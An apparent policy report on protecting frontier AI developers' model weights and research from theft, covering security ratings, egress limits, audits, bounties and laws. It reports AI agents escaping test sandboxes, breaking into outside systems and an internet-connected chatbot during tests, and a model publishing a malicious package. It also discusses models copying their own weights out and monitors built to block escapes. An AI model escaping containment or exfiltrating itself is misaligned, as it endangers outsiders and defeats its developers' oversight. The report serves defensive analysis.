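| 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% | 63% |
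| 20% | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 86% |

Aschenbrenner's conclusion is right if nearly everything leaks now and strict rules would stop it. If only a tenth leaks and the rules halve that, the company and the country are both worse off. The argument depends mainly on how much is leaking, which nobody has measured publicly. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but a successful theft might never become public, so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

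He also points to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's advantage. So a business can combine secrecy with fast research, though a trading strategy may need fewer contributors than a frontier model. It seems sensible to protect the most valuable details first. A company could let everyone know that a training method works but restrict the settings and code needed to reproduce it.

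Such limits should depend on a person's work rather than their nationality. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that excluding foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". Compartmentalisation reduces those risks without assuming which employee will cause trouble. It would not have prevented all of Ding's theft if his job required some of the files, but it can limit how much one person can take.

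### When an archive is no longer too big to search

AI agents weaken the protection that size once gave document archives, as they do for a monorepo. An employee might have permission to open half a million documents but not know which 20 matter. If a person needs two minutes to judge each document, reading them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A hundred AI agents that each need five seconds per document would finish in about seven hours.

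A person using keyword search has to know what to search for, and research projects often have code names. An agent can search by meaning, work out that two names refer to the same project, and combine a setting mentioned in one message with a result in another. Each message may have seemed harmless on its own to whoever set its permissions.

Prosecutors say Alfozan ran such a search with an AI tool built for OpenAI's employees, using it to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that he allegedly asked about meetings with the state AI company HUMAIN and opened a folder of documents on the Saudi government. If this is true, OpenAI itself supplied the search tool. Permissions that seemed harmless when documents were hard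 to find become much riskier once any employee can ask a question and get an answer drawn from all of them.

Companies can compartmentalise the search tool so that it answers only from documents that the person's current work requires. They can also log the questions, since an engineer who asks the tool about executives' travel is easier to notice than one who happens to open a shared calendar. Agents that open thousands of documents in an hour are also easy to notice if someone is monitoring their activity.

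Logs help less when an intruder copies the archive first and searches it elsewhere. Half a million documents of 10 kilobytes each total 5 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a five-terabyte model. A limit on outbound data designed to protect weights might let that much text out unnoticed, so permissions matter more for research documents than for weights.

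## How well the model weights are protected

Nobody has shown that any intruder described so far reached a frontier developer's model weights. Good protection would explain that, but so would a lack of serious attempts or an unnoticed theft. In December 2026 the public got a rare outside estimate of how good the protection is.

### The December 2026 assessments

The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported on 4 December that security reviews had found both companies' defences too weak against sophisticated attempts to steal model weights and other sensitive research. Two people familiar with the matter placed the companies at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Sabah. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs but not a foreign intelligence service. Reuters could not verify the Financial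 Times' report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' defences, as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered this well below the level needed to stop China.

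Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. She also saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* and Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* report that Anthropic replied by accepting that it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers. It called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires companies and governments to work together. Faisal writes that Anthropic also disputed how the assessments had been characterised, because RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters credits RAND only with the scale, so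 the claim that RAND also carried out the assessments is less well sourced. OpenAI replied that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI.

Lack of access is a reasonable objection to a precise score. An outsider can study a company's incidents and published policies and talk to former staff, but cannot check who holds which key or how the company has wired its data centres. The score could err in either direction, since an outsider misses hidden defences as well as hidden weaknesses. But the objection barely weakens the main finding about state attackers, because Anthropic had already conceded that finding in August.

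### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the dangers from the company's own models. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that string together several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met the necessary standard either, and said it was investing heavily to reach it.

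The admission about states is consistent with Anthropic's earlier promises. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of safeguards separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic designed the security half of that standard to protect weights against non-state attackers, and predicted that its first attempt would almost certainly be imperfect. Fifteen months later, it had much more capable models to protect and still did not claim to stop state attackers.

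The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is more awkward because RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A company that cannot stop some of them may fall just short of SL3, which would fit the December rating. But this depends largely on what "sophisticated" means. An engineer who administers the weight servers and secretly works for a foreign intelligence service is part of a state operation, and RAND presumably would not expect SL3 to stop that person.

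Anthropic's report also seems to explain the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview that Bloomberg described, since the model and dates match. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's account. After a tip that April, Anthropic found that several people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models they had not been assigned. The route stayed open for several weeks, including about two in which it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks, which suggests that the barriers between using a model and copying it worked.

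Another disclosure is a reason for caution about what any developer says of its own controls. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months that a safety filter on contractors' chats was not working as intended. The filter targets dangerous biology questions and does not protect weights, but a company that can overlook one failed control for that long could overlook another.

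In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was still moderately reassured, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to disclose them. Disclosure matters when comparing companies, since one that publishes its lapses will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

### No confirmed theft so far

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No developer appears to have confirmed one since. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

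The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly comforting, because a state that stole weights would try to hide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 20% chance that some state had stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 25% chance that the public would learn of such a theft. The chance of a theft that stays secret is then 15%, and the chance of no theft is 80%. Hearing nothing lowers the estimated chance of a theft from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%. Criminals who sold the weights or posted them online would be much easier to notice, so the silence is better evidence against theft by criminals.

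### From a web page to the weights

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question uses the model's weights without having access to the file that contains them. The web server passes the question to another service, which sends it to machines that hold the weights in memory, and only the answer comes back. A careful developer builds several barriers around those machines.

The most basic protection is to keep the weights on a separate network from the web server. If the web server can only send prompts to the model's machines and receive text, an intruder who takes it over can query the model but cannot open the weights file. To reach the file, the intruder would need a second flaw, for example in the service that receives the prompts. The internal network also needs strict limits on outgoing connections, because a thief has to send the file out of the network.

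Engineers sometimes need to handle the weights file directly, so the developer also has to control what its staff can do with it. RAND recommended in 2024 that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Developers can also require a second person's approval before anyone copies or moves the weights.

Two-person approval helps most when the approvers' accounts do not share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one approver's account. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets both accounts 0.25% of the time. If both approvers also use the same sign-in system, and the attacker has a 1% chance of taking control of it, the total rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. Most of that risk comes from the sign-in system, so adding a third approver who uses it would lower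 the total only to about 1%.

Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the weights on a stolen disk. However, the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls a machine at that point may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is a hardware protection meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in an area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and a separate server releases the key only after the processor has proved that it is running approved software.

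On 2 December, in the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces the methods computers use to agree on keys and prove their identity. Stored files normally rely on a different kind of encryption. If the discoveries concern the methods being replaced, a stolen encrypted file should remain hard to read, but an attacker might be able to impersonate a trusted machine and request the key. The discoveries also give states another reason to want these companies' models and research.

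### How long a copy takes

An egress limit slows theft by capping the speed at which data can leave. Copying out a 2-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The delay gives the developer more chances to notice the transfer. For illustration, the table assumes that staff have a 10% chance of spotting it on each full day it continues. The table also includes a thief who first compresses the model to a quarter of its size, which makes it perform somewhat worse.

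| Outflow allowed | Time to copy 2 TB | Chance of detection | Time to copy 0.5 TB | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 0.2% | 8 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 22% | 14 hours | 6% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 91% | 5.8 days | 46% |

Compression costs the defender a lot, so a developer should set the limit for the smallest copy worth stealing, not for the original file.

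A limit also has to be high enough for the product to work. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second is roughly 250,000 tokens a second, which may be too little for a popular service running from one place. If the developer spreads the service over ten sites, each with its own 1-megabyte-a-second limit, a thief with access to all of them can take the full file in 2.3 days. Developers also have legitimate reasons to move whole models between data centres. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, and a thief would look for a way to use one.

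Slowing a theft helps only if someone stops it in time. In September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run by hand after the automatic shutdown failed. In that time, a thief could copy 9 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second, enough for four complete copies of the file in the example. At 1 megabyte per second, the thief would have 9 gigabytes, less than half a percent of one copy.

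### What an application flaw can weaken

Whether a flaw in a website or office tool weakens these barriers depends mostly on what the application shares with the systems behind it:

| Defence | How an application flaw could weaken it | When the defence should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | The application stores a password that works inside the research network | The application can only send prompts and receive text |
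| Few authorised people | The intruder takes over an authorised employee's account | Access to weights requires a separate account and device |
| Approval by two people | The intruder controls the sign-in system both approvers use | Each approver confirms with a physical key |
| Encryption | Keys are in code or files that the intruder can read | Keys never leave dedicated hardware |
| Hardware protection | The intruder gets altered software onto the approved list | Several people must review that software |
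| Egress limit | The intruder can change the limit in a settings file | Separate equipment enforces the limit |

Most of the earlier lapses, including the Redis bug, the Mixpanel theft and the appearance of shared chats in search results, would not have weakened any of these defences.

Hacktron's route from the forum was different because it gave the researchers access to employees' accounts and the monorepo. Developers increasingly define networks, permissions and limits in code, so an intruder who can change that code could in principle weaken several barriers at once. Code review should prevent this, but an intruder who can only read the code may still learn where the barriers are and which systems have exceptions.

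In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents read 956 secrets from a research cluster. This is more worrying than any of the website flaws because some of the secrets belonged to the monitoring system. Barriers that rely on stored passwords are weak against an intruder who has found where the passwords are kept. Hardware protection and a physically enforced limit on outbound data would still help, which is a good argument for funding them.

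A model can also put its own weights at risk by trying to copy itself out. Anthropic covers weight security in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the August report lists weight security among the controls that can block a misbehaving model. An egress limit helps prevent theft by both people and the model because it applies regardless of who or what starts the transfer.

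### What the developers promise

Anthropic has been the most specific about what it is doing now. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

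The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also replacing some third-party software with its own, written with Claude's help. That would reduce its exposure to flaws like the one in libheif, though new code has its own flaws and fewer people outside the company looking for them.

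Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If one in a thousand lay on a route to the weights, Anthropic would have closed 18 such routes. That would be a large improvement, but it would also mean that the weights were poorly protected a year earlier.

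Anthropic's formal commitments are looser than they once were. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It later separated the safeguards it thinks each capability level calls for from those it plans to adopt itself, arguing that the overall risk depends on several developers. That argument is weaker for weight security than for most safeguards, because a developer that protects its own weights prevents their theft even if its competitors do nothing. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of models as a goal.

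OpenAI's known measures are older. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* relays a Financial Times report that the company kept important technology on offline computers, controlled access with fingerprint scans, and had increased security at its data centres. The company also limited who knew about new projects, a practice called "information tenting". Staff working on the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues on the project. Babel's *FT* adds that, to protect model weights, OpenAI let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval.

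Such a rule protects the weights only as well as its approved exceptions allow. A year later, the agents in OpenAI's test sandboxes escaped through Artifactory, the one approved program the sandboxes could reach. Those sandboxes did not store weights, and the rule may be much stricter on the systems that do. Still, the escape is a reason to ask how many exceptions the weight servers have and who reviews them.

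Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its security targets most directly to RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends between level 2 and level 4, depending on what a model can do. It is unclear how close the company has come to those targets. The two people quoted in December rated only OpenAI and Anthropic, so their ratings are not evidence that Google DeepMind is better or worse.

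Critics have long asked for more than targets. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from the leading laboratories and concluded that some of them had very poor protection against espionage. Rosen also said experts had been warning about the problem for years. The companies have done a lot since 2024, but outsiders still have little to judge the result by besides the companies' own word and a few anonymous ratings.

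Developers have good reason not to publish a full description of their defences, because it would help attackers plan. Anthropic's February risk report covers weight security in an appendix of about two pages, with an overview and a list of notable controls. A longer list would have done little to show how well the weights are protected, because readers cannot tell whether the controls work.

Independent evaluators can check controls without making them public. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. This should make it harder for Anthropic to overlook or play down a problem. But METR's main expertise is in assessing what models can do, not whether a spy could copy the weights. The most informative test would probably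 be for a developer to put a worthless file of the same size where the weights are, hire a strong team to steal it, and publish how far the team got and how long staff took to notice. The developer could keep the team's methods secret.

### What SL4 and SL5 would require

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means preparing for an opponent that can routinely use unknown flaws, tamper with equipment before delivery and place people inside the company. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Anthropic's restricted clusters and its effort to replace outside software are steps in that direction.

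RAND's longer-term recommendations are more drastic and are meant to defend against the most capable states. Developers would train and study their most sensitive models on completely isolated networks. They would physically limit how fast data can travel between any device that holds weights and the outside world. They would also need new hardware that prevents the weights from being copied out and lets users only send prompts and receive answers, much as banks' tamper-resistant devices use secret keys without revealing them.

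These requirements are easier to meet for a model used by a few researchers than for one used by millions of people. A commercial service needs copies in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies, and each site has its own technicians, suppliers and visitors. A developer could keep its most dangerous model in one or two places and accept that fewer customers can use it.

Research would also slow down. A researcher who needed special approval ten times a week, waited half an hour each time and could do nothing useful in the meantime would lose five hours, an eighth of a 40-hour week. Isolated networks also make it harder to install new software, work from home or send a puzzling result to a colleague. Measures such as fast approvals and good tools inside the secure network could avoid some of this loss, but probably not all of it.

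Amodei said that only a few months separate the leading US companies, while US models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor but only about a sixth of a nine-month lead over China. If a theft would eliminate that nine-month lead, the delay increases the expected lead over China when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. This calculation attributes the whole delay to weight security, although Anthropic also wanted the time for alignment work. It also leaves out any other harm that stolen weights could cause.

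### Whether companies can get there without governments

The experts quoted by the Financial Times want the developers to work more closely with the US government. Rosen argued that the developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. A company can see attempts against its own network, but an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has compromised a supplier or is trying to recruit an employee. Governments can also investigate people more thoroughly than employers can, and they have teams that know from experience how a state would attack.

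Neuberger's remark implies that the companies should not wait for this help. They do not need classified information to reduce the number of copies, separate accounts, require two approvals and slow outgoing data. These measures cost money and are inconvenient, and the main obstacle seems to be the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. A government could remove much of that disadvantage by imposing the same requirements on everyone, even if it shared no classified information.

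A determined company could probably build most of what SL4 requires, but it would have trouble knowing whether the result would stop an intelligence service. SL5 seems out of reach for a company alone, because the company would have to withstand the highest-priority operations of states with far larger budgets and the ability to bribe or threaten people. Government involvement would not guarantee that the weights stay secure. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, which had more experience protecting secrets than any AI developer has now.

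## What developers, legislators and auditors have done

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies then moved engineers to security work, paused some training and changed how they contain models. These steps go well beyond fixing the flaws that outsiders had found. Most of the evidence that the steps worked comes from the companies themselves, and current laws give outsiders only partial access to further evidence.

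### OpenAI's security sprints

Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to security in August. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a smaller commitment, in which the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. Both reports may refer to the same effort. If the engineers returned to their old jobs after a few weeks, their work reduced the number of bugs but did not enlarge the security team.

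OpenAI has published figures for one such effort, a "security sprint" across more than 100 service areas that took precedence over everything except critical business operations. AI agents did much of the work. They listed the company's systems, searched them for flaws, tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, and wrote fixes, while people reviewed the consequential changes. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which is fast but also means that at least that many were open when the sprint began.

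The agents marked 37% of their findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running service. Failure to reproduce a finding did not always mean it was a false alarm, because missing software sometimes kept a test from running properly. After this testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, but that rate does not measure how many real flaws the agents missed, which matters more to anyone worried about an intruder. OpenAI could estimate that number by planting 100 flaws in copies of its services. If the agents found 80, they would probably be missing about a fifth of the real flaws of similar difficulty.

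The sprint also showed that some fixes merged into OpenAI's code had not been deployed. Hacktron got into the forum through the same kind of gap. OpenAI now retests more of its fixes after deploying them.

AI systems also sort almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before a person sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Some detections trigger limited automatic responses, but people still make the decisions with serious consequences. In June, staff saw an alert about the agents and advised that the test could continue, so faster sorting would not have been enough.

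On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint with Cathedral Systems, the start-up whose break-in at Anthropic had become public a week earlier. The Indian Express notes that the announcement followed Reuters' questions about years of staff warnings. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. Outsiders are more likely to question an arrangement that employees take for granted. But OpenAI chose the testers, and it is unclear whether the company will publish their findings.

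### Pauses as a security measure

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

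Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic was responding to the break-ins during Irregular's tests and to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that the institute had deliberately allowed.

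A pause protects outsiders from the paused activity while engineers repair the environment. It does not protect weights already on the company's servers, and its lasting value depends on what the engineers change. OpenAI used the time to isolate jobs more strictly, remove shared services that might be vulnerable and reduce standing permissions. It designed the new network controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service would not give an intruder access to the internet or another internal network. This design applies the security mindset to the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in.

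An agent in a training run still reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, a month after OpenAI described these controls, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. By 23 October, it had described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) then set out a simpler and stricter rule, that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access at all. The company now cuts the whole cluster off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out.

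OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies provide a check on the research teams, but neither is independent, because they belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

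### Anthropic's redirected engineers

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that about 150 product engineers would work mainly on security. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* calls this a secondment, which suggests it was temporary. In November the company said it was moving more than 100 additional people, including senior technical leaders, to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur. Dozens had already moved from the teams that train and run its models. Taking people from those teams is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than hiring consultants, so the moves are decent evidence that management takes the problem seriously.

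Anthropic also built a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. CNA quotes the company as saying the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should be much faster than the manual shutdowns at OpenAI, if the program detects the attempt. It would have been most likely to succeed in the Irregular tests, where internet access was itself the warning sign.

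Anthropic had announced an earlier programme in March 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports plans for several clearance levels, permissions tied to each job, an in-house security team and searches for listening devices. The searches looked prescient 18 months later, when OpenAI found a recorder behind a television. It is less clear how far Anthropic got with the permissions. If Cathedral did reach Slack messages about advanced models through sales and office software, some of those tools still had access to too much data.

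### How much of this outsiders have checked

The measures differ in how far they have got and in who vouches for them:

| Measure | Progress, by the developer's account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first sprint | Completed | OpenAI's own figures |
| OpenAI's next sprint | Planned in November 2026 | Cathedral will take part |
| OpenAI's regular reviews of internal tools | Under way | OpenAI's statement to Reuters |
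| OpenAI's training without internet access | In use by November 2026 | Attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI's account of the July incident | Published in August 2026 | CrowdStrike and METR examined it |
| Anthropic's program for blocking escapes | In use by August 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic's 18,000 security repairs | Completed | Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic's clearance levels | Announced in March 2025 | Current state unclear |

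The strongest outside checks concern what went wrong in July. OpenAI worked with advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm its understanding of the incident, and it published an independent review by METR. Neither shows that the replacement defences work. In August, Anthropic was still "planning" a METR review of its own incidents, according to ITPro.

### Larger rewards for outside researchers

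Outsiders can verify OpenAI's new bounties, since researchers know what they receive. In an example the company gives, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500, the amount Hacktron received, to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

The larger number assumes every bonus. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a new feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. Its worked total implies another 1.15 for the highest loyalty tier:

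$30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ $51,577

A newcomer with an excellent report on an older feature would get $34,500, assuming newcomers receive no loyalty bonus, which is still more than five times the old amount. OpenAI's quality bonus also addresses the growing problem of unreliable reports by favouring researchers who prove that an attack works. The open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI.

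Punto Informatico considered OpenAI's previous bug bounty rewards rather low compared with competitors'. Google had already raised its rewards fivefold in 2024 and argued that flaws become harder to find as products become more secure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*.

OpenAI's separate safety bounty covers text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data, but the attack must work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). That threshold seems too strict, because an attacker who sends the text to 1,000 people would have 100 victims even if it worked only one time in ten.

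### What Google, Meta and xAI have promised

Company-wide changes at Google, Meta and xAI are harder to track. OpenAI says Google is among the companies exploring an automated system like OpenAI's for finding and fixing flaws, but much of the comparable evidence about all three companies comes from their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve such frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It uses "containment" to mean security controls that stop people from stealing a model or stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

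One of the two aspects of containment the study scored was whether a company states how strong its protection must be for a given model. Google DeepMind scored 75% because it ties its models' abilities to RAND's security levels and gives reasons. Meta also scored 75%. It wrote, for example, that only a small number of experts may have access to a model at its highest risk level. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not state what protection would be sufficient.

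The companies rank quite differently on the other aspect, how fully they describe the protection itself. Amazon led with 74%, and its framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names particular encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Meta had set a security goal but said almost nothing about how it would reach it, while OpenAI had listed many precautions without saying which attackers they should stop.

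Evidence that the measures work was weak throughout. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for showing that its measures meet their targets, partly because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest for outside verification, at 25% each.

The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety document it had committed to. A company that encrypts everything to Amazon's stated standard would still be vulnerable if an employee left the key in a code repository. The study also used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The study is therefore better evidence of what each company has publicly committed to than of whose weights are safest.

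### What the law lets outsiders see

That distinction has legal consequences in California, where SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially identical text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

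Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers must assess the risks of such use and report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This matters because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its official announcement.

Neither law sets a minimum standard of security. A company must describe what it does and keep to the description, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. It would be hard to prove that xAI had broken a commitment to "appropriate" standards, and much easier to prove a breach by Amazon, which names the encryption it uses. The maximum fine is also small for these companies, at about 1.3% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

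SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For comparison, OpenAI took 30 days after discovering the intrusion into the Australian health portal to tell the Australian government. But SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that used the model quietly.

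Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect their models against insiders and against the models copying themselves out. They must also give the European AI Office a description of all the security measures they have put in place. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission made information requests in August 2026, and at the end of that month CNA reported that EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

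| Rule | Covers weights? | Covers user data? | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Not directly | The public, with redactions, and state officials |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Not its main concern | The European AI Office |
| GDPR | Not as such | Yes | Data-protection authorities, and users if a breach puts them at high risk |

In California, the public can read a company's promises but usually not the evidence that it keeps them. In Europe, officials can see more of that evidence, but the public sees less. The rules protecting user data are older and stricter. In Italy, for example, OpenAI faced a charge for notifying the wrong authority.

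Other American measures are weaker or have not started. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028. Federal policy relies on cybersecurity tests and the White House accord of September 2026. Both are voluntary, so neither gives outsiders the right to demand anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for much stronger rules. As Mathur describes his proposal, companies would have to assess security and alignment risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. A company that already has 150 engineers working on security could meet such rules more easily than a small competitor, but the rules would also constrain Anthropic when it was tempted to hurry.

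### Questions from Congress

Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, but a public letter can make an inadequate answer embarrassing. Representative Ro Khanna sent letters on 30 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, had a longer exchange with Anthropic about Claude's break-ins during tests. Anthropic replied to his first questions, and in a follow-up his office called what the company had disclosed "troubling on its own terms".

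Casar pointed out that Anthropic started checking its tests two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. That was a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had in the spring. It applies less to the live detection Anthropic has added since, though the company has not yet shown how well this works.

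He also asked for evidence besides transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who relies on that reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. Network records would show the connection to the real internet regardless of what the model concluded, so they are better evidence of whether a test environment was isolated.

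### How an audit would verify security

Letters and frameworks let the company choose its own evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get access to confidential material, check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Information security, including the theft of models and user data, is one of the four subjects the audits would cover.

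Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company because a part can look sound in isolation. Someone reviewing OpenAI's sandboxes in June 2026 might have found each one properly closed and missed the package server they all shared. The auditors would also look at hardware, records of decisions and training processes, and interview staff. Interviews could have been especially useful at OpenAI, where employees had been warning about internal access for years.

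Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. RAND's levels instead describe which attackers a company can stop. At the first assurance level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

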